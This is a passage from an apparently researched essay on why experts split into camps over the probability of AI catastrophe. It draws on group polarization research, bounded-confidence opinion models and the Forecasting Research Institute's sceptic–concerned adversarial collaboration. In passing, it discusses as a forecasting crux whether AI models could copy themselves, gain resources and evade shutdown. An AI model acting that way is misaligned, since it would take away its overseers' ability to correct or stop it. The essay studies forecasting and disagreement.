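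Researchers also hear from the other side. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments in which 455 undergraduates took part in groups made up of opposed subgroups. The gap between the subgroups should have grown if people mainly want to distinguish themselves, and shrunk if they mainly respond to arguments. It shrank a lot, though the experiments also found a much smaller polarization of the usual kind. The gap shrank less on popular topics, perhaps because people had already heard the arguments. Most people who debate AI catastrophe professionally now know the arguments on both sides, so a debate between the camps might move them very little.

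### Groupthink and plain averaging

People often use "group polarization" and "groupthink" interchangeably. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1972 to explain bad decisions. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* defines groupthink as members changing their opinions to match what they believe is the group's consensus. Typical symptoms are feeling invulnerable, pressuring dissenters to keep quiet and explaining away warnings.

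Group polarization and groupthink can occur separately. The three researchers who pooled their alarming reasons polarized through open discussion, without silencing anyone. If an institute's staff all said 25% because each wrongly believed the others were sure of it, that would be groupthink, but the staff wouldn't have moved towards an extreme. Groupthink theory therefore doesn't predict whether camps move apart. It does suggest that people will give one estimate at work and another on an anonymous form, whereas in the Colorado groups even the anonymous answers became more extreme.

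Groups can also converge by plain averaging. In Muzafer Sherif's experiments in the 1930s, people judged how far a point of light had moved, and those who answered in front of others converged on the middle of the range. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* contrasts this with polarization, in which a group may end up more extreme than any of its members were at the start. Three colleagues with estimates of 60, 80 and 94% would settle at 78% by averaging, while polarization would take them higher. Both processes bring members closer together, so a narrower spread inside a camp doesn't show which one happened.

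Averaging can also eliminate camps. Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* describes a standard model in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. If everyone gives at least some weight to everyone else, and the weights stay the same, the group always reaches consensus. In this model, MIRI and the optimists would eventually arrive at the same estimate even if they gave each other's opinions only a little weight.

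Real camps haven't merged, and one explanation is that people keep giving weight to their original opinions. In an example that Hegselmann and Krause take from Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. They influence each other a good deal but never reach consensus. A researcher who forms an all-things-considered belief by combining colleagues' views with an independent impression behaves much like a person in this model.

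### Camps without an outward shift

Camps can also stay apart if people ignore anyone whose opinion is too different from their own. Hegselmann and Krause call this bounded confidence. In each round of their model, everyone adopts the plain average of the opinions within a fixed distance of their own, called the threshold, with their own opinion included. Everyone updates at the same time, and the rounds continue until no opinion changes.

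Hegselmann and Krause simulated this with 625 people whose opinions started at random points between 0 and 1. In single runs from the same starting opinions, a threshold of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps and 0.25 produced consensus. They repeated the simulation 50 times at each of 40 thresholds and again found that the number of opinions generally fell from many to two and then one as the threshold rose.

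Two camps can form even when the starting opinions are evenly spaced. Someone at the edge of the range has neighbours on only one side, so the edges move inwards first. Opinions cluster just inside the edges, and each cluster draws in people from nearer the centre. Eventually the centre empties and the split becomes permanent, because nobody on one side is close enough to influence anyone on the other.

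Suppose the model has six people, with estimates of 1, 3, 20, 35, 95 and 99%. In the first case, they measure distance in log-odds and listen to anyone within 1.7, meaning anyone whose odds are within a factor of about 5.5 of their own. The estimates of 1% and 3% are 1.1 apart, 20% and 35% are 0.8 apart, and 95% and 99% are 1.65 apart, so each person listens to the other member of their pair. The pairs don't listen to each other because the gaps between them are 2.1 and 3.6. Each pair adopts its average in the first round, and nobody moves after that.

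With a threshold of 20 percentage points, the person at 20% listens to both optimists and the person at 35%, so all four converge in two rounds.

| Starting estimate | 1% | 3% | 20% | 35% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.7 in log-odds, final | 1.7% | 1.7% | 27% | 27% | 98% | 98% |
| Threshold 20 points, after one round | 8% | 8% | 14.8% | 27.5% | 97% | 97% |
| Threshold 20 points, final | 14.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 97% | 97% |

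The first rule produces a result much like the three-camp account, with optimists at about 2%, a middle camp at 27% and a near-certain camp at 98%. But each camp's average in log-odds is exactly where it started, so no camp has moved outwards. The most extreme people have become slightly less extreme. Under the second rule, the optimists' estimates rise to about 15%, whereas group polarization predicts that they would fall.

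The number of camps is sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 1.7 to 2.1 in log-odds is just enough to let the people at 3% and 20% hear each other, and after four rounds the lower four all reach about 8%. Nobody has measured the distance at which AI researchers stop listening, or whether they judge distance in log-odds, so the example shows only that camps could form this way. (Hegselmann and Krause use the word "polarisation" for an outcome with two camps, which is not the same as group polarization.)

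Averaging can look more like polarization when the threshold is lopsided. In some of the simulations, people listened to opinions up to 0.25 above their own but only up to 0.10 below, and opinions drifted towards the top of the scale. A camp's average could rise in the same way if worried researchers take more worried colleagues seriously and dismiss less worried ones. But an average can never exceed the highest estimate in it. If a camp starts with estimates between 60% and 90% and ends at 95%, its members must have done something other than average their opinions. They might have shared new arguments, reacted to a rival camp or learned from events outside the group.

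## What happens when the camps argue with each other?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice had people with low and high estimates of AI risk argue with each other at length, and they didn't come close to agreeing either time. In the first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), Karger and colleagues found that even rewards for persuasion hardly changed either side's views.

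*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several readers who thought the tournament hadn't given the arguments a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and had to absorb it alongside a dozen other questions. Damien Laird wrote that discussion within teams seemed to decline as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI designed a smaller and more intensive project to address these objections, and Lohn's figures of 0.1% and 25% come from it.

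### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. FRI chose sceptics who had put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in particular fields. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people it expected to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first candidates, and FRI then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

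Because FRI chose people for their different estimates, the changes over the eight weeks are more informative than the starting figures.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. FRI asked the sceptics to begin by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could transform the world this century. Most sceptics also attended three one-hour sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

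The two groups debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with one person from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are events (usually before 2030) that would change someone's estimate. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and four that took about an hour each.

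FRI defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and the economy running wouldn't count.

### Who changed their estimate, and why

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were still about 200 times those implied by the sceptics'.

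Many individuals did change their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them. Five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

The debate explains only part of the fall in the concerned group. The six reductions add up to 55 percentage points, and 38 of those came from three people who cited how politicians and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to talk about regulation. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

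The next largest reduction, from 65% to 55%, came from someone who gave more weight after the discussions to takeovers that people survive. Such a takeover needn't meet FRI's definition, so this person may have been just as worried as before about losing control to AI. Another participant went from 22.9% to 17.5% after deciding that *Homo sapiens*' record of wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought. The sixth participant gave no reason.

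Some of the sceptics were responding to arguments. One raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because of the danger of a period when AI systems are gaining control but aren't yet clearly superior to people. Another realised there was about a 50% chance events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it must already be too low. A third made several cuts to their estimate, then doubled the result because most people's estimates were higher.

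The project had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating, so we can't tell how far the concerned group's estimates would have fallen anyway.

The sceptics spent more time on the project and got extra material from the other side, yet their median barely moved. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics are unworried because they don't know the arguments. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, 80 hours of work should have raised the sceptics' estimates considerably. Field's correlation could also arise because people who are already worried choose to study AI safety. However, FRI's sceptics had already spent months on these questions in the XPT, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

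Both groups seem to have understood the arguments they rejected. In a survey at the end, FRI asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that killing everyone is hard and that the case for doom is mostly theoretical. Sceptics correctly reported that alignment is an unsolved technical problem and that competition may make AI companies careless. The comparison is informal because FRI itself judged whether the lists matched. Some participants also thought the other side had misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic said the same of the concerned group.

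Opponents in other fields don't usually convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey asking scholars whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### Did each side come to agree more closely?

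Rosenberg and colleagues published the first and last forecasts of all 22 people, which makes it possible to calculate the spread inside each group. One sceptic mistyped a first forecast of one in a million as one in a billion. With that corrected, the sceptics' first forecasts spanned 14.9 units of log-odds instead of 17.2. The table uses the corrected figure.

| Measure of spread | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end |
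|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, percentage points | 61 | 52.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 19.5 | 14.7 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Range, log-odds | 3.8 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 9.9 |
| Standard deviation, log-odds | 1.12 | 1.04 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

All of these measures except one fell, but a single person in each group accounted for most of the change in log-odds. In the concerned group, that person went from 60% to 30%. If that person had stayed at 60%, the standard deviation would have fallen only to 18.4 percentage points, and in log-odds it would have risen slightly, to 1.17. That person's main reason for the change was the political response, so even this convergence had little to do with the debate.

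One sceptic raised their estimate a hundredfold, from one in a hundred million to one in a million, and said they made the last tenfold increase "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Without that change, the standard deviation in log-odds would have stayed at 4.4. The other sceptics, apart from the one who had made the typing error, ended up slightly further apart than they began.

So the members of neither group generally moved closer to each other. The gap between the two groups' averages shrank on both scales, whereas the camps in Colorado moved apart. The share of the variance that lies between the groups still rose, from 53% to 57% with estimates measured in percentage points and from 53% to 60% in log-odds, but only because the variance within the groups fell proportionally more than the variance between them.

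### A weak test of polarization

The concerned group's median estimate fell by 0.29 units of log-odds and the sceptics' rose by 0.18, the opposite of what group polarization would have produced.

This result counts most against the idea that people move away from their rivals. FRI placed participants in two opposing groups, and some wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team", so anyone inclined to define themselves against the other camp could have done so. Four sceptics lowered their estimates, but none gave the other side's behaviour as a reason. One made the estimate consistent with their own calculations, and another had come to expect regulation to slow AI down.

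The result is much weaker evidence against persuasive arguments theory, which predicts that people become more extreme when they hear mostly their own side. In the earlier example, three researchers knew six different alarming reasons between them, and all knew the same reassuring one. Suppose three sceptics know six different reassuring reasons between them, and all know the same alarming one. As before, each alarming reason doubles the odds and each reassuring one halves them. If the two groups meet separately, the researchers go from 67% to 97% and the sceptics from 33% to 3%. If all six meet together, they hear seven reasons on each side and settle at 50%. A study of the joint meeting would find perfect agreement, although the same six people would have polarized if they had met only with their own side.

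The participants also stayed in their usual social circles during the project. The median concerned participant spent about four hours a week on it, and could have spent the rest of the week with colleagues who shared their worries. McCluskey wrote that after enough time on the LessWrong forum he had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who considered recent AI advances mostly hype, so he hadn't prepared to argue with any in the XPT.

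FRI may also have recruited people whose camps had finished polarizing years earlier.

Before the XPT formed mixed teams, superforecasters and experts talked separately. Comparing each person's forecasts from before and after that stage would be a better test of whether discussion among like-minded people makes their forecasts more extreme. The test would still be imperfect, because FRI had grouped people by type of expertise rather than by outlook on AI, and many would already have known the arguments.

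### How much could events before 2030 settle?

The crux that stood out in the participants' search was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The median probability was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics.

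FRI calculated how much the answer would reduce disagreement for each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. These are the estimates of existential catastrophe from the pair in the middle of that ranking:

| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
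| If it doesn't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The sceptic put the chance of such a finding at 15% and the concerned participant put it at 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22% using the geometric mean of their odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%. The two would end up further apart if METR found the abilities, so all of the expected convergence comes from the case in which METR doesn't find them and the concerned participant lowers their estimate of the risk.

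One near-term question explains about 5% of the disagreement, although people sometimes summarise the result as if the figure covered near-term questions in general. FRI didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together. The figure also averages over outcomes that people consider unlikely. If METR did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later be at 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would already put their estimate above 0.1%.

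Even a tenfold rise would leave the median sceptic below the concerned group's lowest final estimate, which was 2.4%. Another event on FRI's list was a pair of AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second causing at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate would still be only 1.3%.

Forecasts whose outcomes are already known haven't settled the argument either. In the XPT, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, though the experts were closer. FRI's wider check of near-term accuracy didn't favour either group. A sceptic could reasonably accept that AI is advancing faster than expected without concluding that the concerned group understands the danger better.

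### Where the rest of the gap comes from

Both groups expected powerful AI, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

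Sceptics expected many important tasks to still need people, robotics to progress slowly and businesses to take time to adopt new technology. They gave a median probability of 20.4% that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

The groups were much closer when FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the typical country's average life rating to below 4 out of 10.

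| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to be consistent. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise timing, since the concerned group expects most of the danger before 2100 and the sceptics spread it over a thousand years.

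The choice of outcomes matters at least as much. By the end of the project, the camps' medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 5.3 units of log-odds apart. When disasters short of existential catastrophe were included, the gap was 1.9 by 2100 and 0.4 over 1,000 years. Most of the narrowing in log-odds therefore comes from including those disasters, not from extending the deadline. In percentage points, including them widens the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period narrows it.

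Where the two groups agree, they are also partly worried about different things. The concerned group's median for an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was about 0.02%. But the sceptics' median for humans using AI to make life miserable by 2100, for instance through a global surveillance state, was 4%, twice the concerned group's.

The two sides also trust different kinds of evidence. Both thought there was a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it carefully would accept. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics doubted that long theoretical arguments, whether alarming or reassuring, could predict the future. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly,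 while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

People in the same group who gave similar estimates didn't always reason the same way. The concerned participants agreed about several cruxes. For example, all of them would be less worried if respected alignment researchers became less worried. But they disagreed about what it would mean if AI made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Six thought this would make catastrophe less likely, because it would suggest that people can control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. The other five thought it would make catastrophe more likely.

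## Is there direct evidence of conformity inside a camp?

To observe conformity directly, a researcher needs to catch an estimate moving towards the group's and to know why it moved. Three comparisons would help:

| Comparison | Sign of conformity | Closest data on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same people before and after joining a camp | They move towards their new colleagues by more than similar people elsewhere do | Apparently none |
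| Anonymous and public answers | Public answers lie closer to what the camp approves of | Surveys that put different questions to different people |
| Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs | The beliefs lie closer to the camp's average than the impressions do | Statements by a few individuals |

Most of the evidence is less direct, consisting of answers to hypothetical questions, guesses about what colleagues think, and people's own accounts of pressure.

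### Deferring on purpose

Some people openly change their estimates because of other people's. *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the concept to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Rolf Nelson wanted a name for people's opinions before they had "factored in the opinions of the others". An independent impression can take account of other people's reasons, but not the bare fact that they hold the view. So if colleagues' arguments persuade a researcher that the chance of catastrophe is 40%, her independent impression is 40%. The gap between that figure and her final estimate would measure how much she defers to other people's views, but not how much their arguments have persuaded her.

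Michael Aird, the forum reader whose predictions for Bensinger's 2021 survey came out too low, also answered its first question himself. He gave about 4%, which he labelled an all-things-considered belief. He noticed that this was well below the 14% average he predicted for the respondents, though he expected them to know much more about the subject than he did. He attributed the difference mainly to the people he was deferring to. He also gave weight to people who don't research long-term AI topics, and he gave MIRI less weight than he expected it to have in the survey.

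Aird expected MIRI staff to make up a quarter of the respondents and to average 40%, and everyone else to average 7%. Those figures imply an overall average of about 15%. Cutting MIRI's weight from a quarter to a tenth would lower it to about 10%. That is still more than twice his own answer, so his views about MIRI can't account for the whole difference. He never stated his independent impression, so we can't tell how much deference changed his answer, or in which direction.

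Other people's estimates may have influenced even the steps in his own reasoning. For one step, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2055 from anything other than transformative AI at 2%. He wrote that this number rested on "basically nothing" and that he might have picked it to fit with views such as those of the philosopher Toby Ord.

People who keep the two figures apart often do so to avoid information cascades, in which early speakers have too much influence. Suppose five colleagues have independent impressions that average 28%, with one at 60% and four at 20%. They speak in turn, and each states the midpoint between their own impression and the average of the estimates they have heard so far. If the person at 60% speaks first, the stated estimates are 60, 40, 35, 32.5 and about 31%, which average 40%. If that person speaks last, the average is 24%. The order of speaking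 changes the group's average by 16 points, even though everyone has behaved reasonably.

Hinton is the best-known person to have given both figures. Deferring to others, who were less worried than he was, lowered his estimate from above 50% to 10–20%.

One reader of Bensinger's results suggested that future surveys ask for both figures, and predicted that the all-things-considered beliefs would be closer together. If so, the difference in spread would show how much of a camp's agreement comes from deliberate deference.

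### Would people change their minds if their peers did?

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how they would respond if people they trusted changed their minds. One question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their probability of an existential catastrophe from AI had halved. The other was whether the median superforecaster from the earlier tournament would, in 2030, give AI extinction by 2100 a probability of at least 5%, up from about 0.4% in 2022.

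| | Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Superforecasters reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Concerned group** | | |
| Chance that this happens | 20% | 30% |
| Own estimate if it does | 6% | 28% |
| Own estimate if it doesn't | 32% | 17% |
| Value of knowing the answer | 2.43% | 0.43% |
| **Sceptics** | | |
| Chance that this happens | 3% | 5% |
| Own estimate if it does | 0.10% | 1% |
| Own estimate if it doesn't | 0.10% | 0.02% |
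| Value of knowing the answer | 0% | 1.15% |

Each figure is the median for a group of 11, so the figures in a column may not fit together exactly. The value of an answer is how much a person expects to learn from it, as a share of what they would learn from being told for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 28%. If the event didn't happen, their estimate would fall to 15.7%. For that person, knowing whether the event will happen has a value of about 2%.

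For each group, the question about its own peers had the highest value of all the questions due to be answered by 2030, but only by a small margin. Among concerned participants, a question about war between major powers scored 2.04%. Among sceptics, a question about whether METR would find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown scored 0.90%.

The sceptics were the more closed group by this measure. The median sceptic would not have changed their view if alignment researchers had changed theirs, whereas the concerned group would have learned something from the superforecasters. The sceptics' third most valuable question, on whether technology capable of killing everyone will exist by 2100, also depended on what a panel of superforecasters would say.

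Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers as a source of information than responding to pressure. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something surprising. The sizes of the changes give this some support. The median concerned participant began the project at 25% and would fall to 6%, well past the halving that the question required of the five researchers. Someone who only wanted to match the researchers could have stopped at 12.5%. A fall to 6% makes more sense if participants were imagining a breakthrough in alignment, which they would also have heard about themselves.

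The five researchers also don't come from one camp. Soares is at MIRI, Nanda and Shah work at Google DeepMind, and Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. So the concerned group's answers show respect for alignment researchers in general rather than loyalty to a single institute.

The sceptics' answers are harder to interpret. If the superforecasters' median rose from 0.4% to 5%, a roughly thirteenfold increase in odds, the median sceptic's odds would rise about tenfold. That increase is nearly as large, and it could reflect either trust in the group or a wish to stay close to it.

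Rosenberg and colleagues leave separating the two for future work. One way would be to ask participants whether they would change their minds if their peers did so for reasons the participants had already heard and rejected. Anyone who would must be responding to their peers' change of mind itself, but they could be doing so because they trust their peers' judgement or because they want to fit in.

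### What researchers think their colleagues believe

People can also conform to an opinion that their group doesn't hold. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale, first giving their own views and later what they thought the community as a whole believed.

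Most respondents didn't expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues were. They predicted that the community would see alignment work as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, but most respondents disagreed with that view.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents to the alignment survey did accurately predict how popular various research directions were. In a parallel survey of about 250 people active in effective altruism, respondents overestimated how promising the community considered work on AI and other existential risks. Their average prediction was 4.43 out of 5, while the actual average rating was 3.84.

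Psychologists call this pattern pluralistic ignorance. AE Studio likens it to the false consensus effect, but that means assuming that others share your view, and these respondents assumed that others didn't. Pluralistic ignorance can make a group appear to agree when it doesn't. Suppose ten colleagues have private estimates between 10% and 30%, but each thinks the other nine are at about 40%. None of them wants to seem complacent, so they all say "about 40%" in meetings. Each then hears nine people say 40%, which seems to confirm the mistake, and a visitor would wrongly conclude that they all believe it.

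AE Studio's data don't show that this happens with p(doom), because the published results include no question about it. They also don't show that anyone changed what they said. Respondents may have got a false impression simply because alarmed people write more. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, people with high estimates tended to leave more comments of substance than people with low ones, which is slight evidence for this explanation.

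The respondents may not have known the field well, since only about 40% had been in it for two years or more. AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The employers that respondents named include OpenAI and Anthropic but not MIRI.

The survey is mild evidence against conformity in belief, at least on these questions. If the respondents had fully adopted what they thought was the community's view, their own answers would have matched their predictions of it. They could still have moved partway toward that view, and we can't rule that out without knowing their earlier opinions.

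### Who reports pressure, and in which direction?

People with high estimates describe pressure both to raise their numbers and to lower them, depending on who is listening.

One forecaster wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he felt uneasy about pressure in his "social bubble" to accept Soares's argument against a method Joseph Carlsmith had used. The method splits AI catastrophe into steps that must all occur and multiplies their probabilities, so six steps at 80% each give 26%. Soares argues that this makes the estimate too low, so accepting his argument means giving a higher one. The forecaster wanted to give the argument some weight, but felt he was expected to treat it as having settled the matter. He still thought the risk depends on several things all going wrong.

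Other people felt pressure to give lower numbers. One respondent to the August 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers worried that answering honestly would make them or the community look weird, because they were giving 65% to things they expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. They gave their real answer anyway. But they recalled that in conversations with people likely to be put off by high numbers, they had given lower chances of transformative AI within ten years than they usually would, without meaning to, and had noticed this afterward.

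Based on years of conversations, Bensinger thought such pressure was common. He suggested that people who call a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sound like sober scientists, while people who call it likely sound like doomsday prophets. If he was right, anonymous estimates should be higher than public ones. His survey's results fit that prediction, ranking roughly fourth highest among about 15 estimates that one reader had collected. However, three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower figures than his. The questions and respondents differed too much for the comparison to settle whether he was right. Bensinger also removed respondents' names from his survey only before publishing it, so those who gave their names knew that a MIRI employee would see their answers.

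Soares thinks people who worry about AI say too little. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges them to state their beliefs "loudly and often", without acting as if those beliefs were shameful. He is asking people to say what they already think, which would reduce conformity. But in a group that admires this kind of courage, a member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% might start to feel that the estimate sounds timid.

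Readers of the essay disagreed over whether the problem exists. One couldn't think of anybody who held back in front of elected officials for this reason, another found that very implausible, and a third regretted having been too cautious in the past. (Some hedging may also be sincere. A person who can't decide between 25% and 90% will sound tentative in front of any audience.)

At the AI companies, the main testimony is about pressure to sound less worried. Coxon claims that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private, but this concerns what they say, not what they believe. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, which makes it harder to argue that he was promoting the company's technology for money. He may still have wanted attention for his cause, and nobody else can check what he heard in private.

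His colleagues' support is more informative because they still worked at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees confirmed some of what he had said, and that Hubinger, the head of alignment science, added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Any pressure on staff to sound reassuring didn't stop Hubinger from saying that publicly. The person who told Tegmark that fear for his career kept him from signing a statement against racing to superintelligence described a stronger effect, but he is anonymous.

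Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger replied that "we really do". These are claims about what colleagues think, which AE Studio's respondents misjudged by overestimating how alarmed their colleagues were. An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would be better evidence than statements from two worried people who work, or used to work, there.

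First-hand accounts of sceptics pressing each other to keep their estimates low are hard to find. Sceptics may feel less of this pressure because they have no shared institute or forum. Or the pressure could go unreported, because sceptics write much less about their own community than people on LessWrong do.

Sceptics complain about pressure from the other side. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions asked respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at every task. His refusal left the results with one fewer sceptical answer.

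### Dissent in public

Members of each camp openly contradict their own side. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a reader disputed his remark that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the danger is really small. The reader cited Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky whose p(doom) was around 1%, and another reader agreed that Soares was wrong. Pope had left the site by then. A forum can tolerate dissent and still become more uniform if dissenters get tired and leave.

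Company staff also disagree in public about how much they know and how seriously their colleagues take the risk, as the posts by Wolfe, Hubinger and Coxon in September 2026 showed.

Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project rejected the label. One described themselves as "risk concerned" and put the other group's name in quotation marks because they thought it applied to them too. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity, since both were far too high. Neither changed their estimate, but both showed more concern than people expect from someone who gives a low one.

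### Influence on belief

Nearly all of the testimony about pressure concerns what people say rather than what they believe. The forecaster who felt pushed to accept Soares's argument didn't accept it. The respondent whose estimate was 65% reported that number. Coxon complains that people's private views differ from their public ones, which would mean that pressure on what they say had not changed what they believe.

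There are two documented cases of someone changing an estimate because of other people's estimates. Hinton lowered his, and one of the 2023 sceptics doubled theirs because most people's were higher. Both moved towards the middle of the field. If most deference is like this, it brings the camps closer together and can't be what separated them.

Two cases are far too few to establish that, and people notice deliberate deference much more easily than the gradual kind. Someone who has absorbed a camp's outlook over ten years of talking with its members will sincerely report it as an independent impression, even on an anonymous form. To detect this, an institute could ask job applicants for their p(doom) before deciding whom to hire, then ask both the recruits and the rejected applicants again a year later. If the recruits had moved towards the staff's average while rejected applicants with similar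 initial estimates hadn't changed theirs, the recruits' new colleagues would be the most likely reason.

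## Could a camp agree without conformity?

Colleagues can give similar estimates even if none of them has adjusted their estimate towards the others'. Through sorting, their employer may attract people who already agree and lose those who don't. Or they may reach similar estimates because they each accept the same premises. Distinguishing these explanations from conformity requires looking at how people join, leave and reason.

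### Arriving and leaving

Sociologists call the tendency of similar people to associate homophily. We could distinguish it from influence only if we knew what people thought before they met.

People have strong reasons to choose work that fits their estimate of AI risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% has little reason to spend a career preventing it, and someone at 95% would struggle to justify training AI models. This sorting can begin before anyone applies for a job. Suppose 800 people start reading a four-step argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, and at each step half of the remaining readers reject it and stop. The 50 who finish accept every step. If an institute built on that argument hires from this group, its staff will already agree closely on their first day.

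Departures can have a similar effect. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares them to atoms escaping from a trap. The fastest atoms take more than their share of the energy with them, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. Similarly, the members who leave a group after a shock may be its moderates, so the average view of those who stay becomes more extreme. In one of the essay's examples, a few social democrats on a mailing list insulted the libertarians until most of them quit, and the list moved well to the left.

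Suppose five colleagues put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20, 50, 70, 80 and 90%, an average of 62%. If the two with the lowest estimates leave, the average rises to 80% and the range shrinks from 70 points to 20. The group has become more extreme and more alike, as it would under group polarization, although nobody has changed their mind. The Colorado experiment avoided this problem by measuring the same people before and after discussion.

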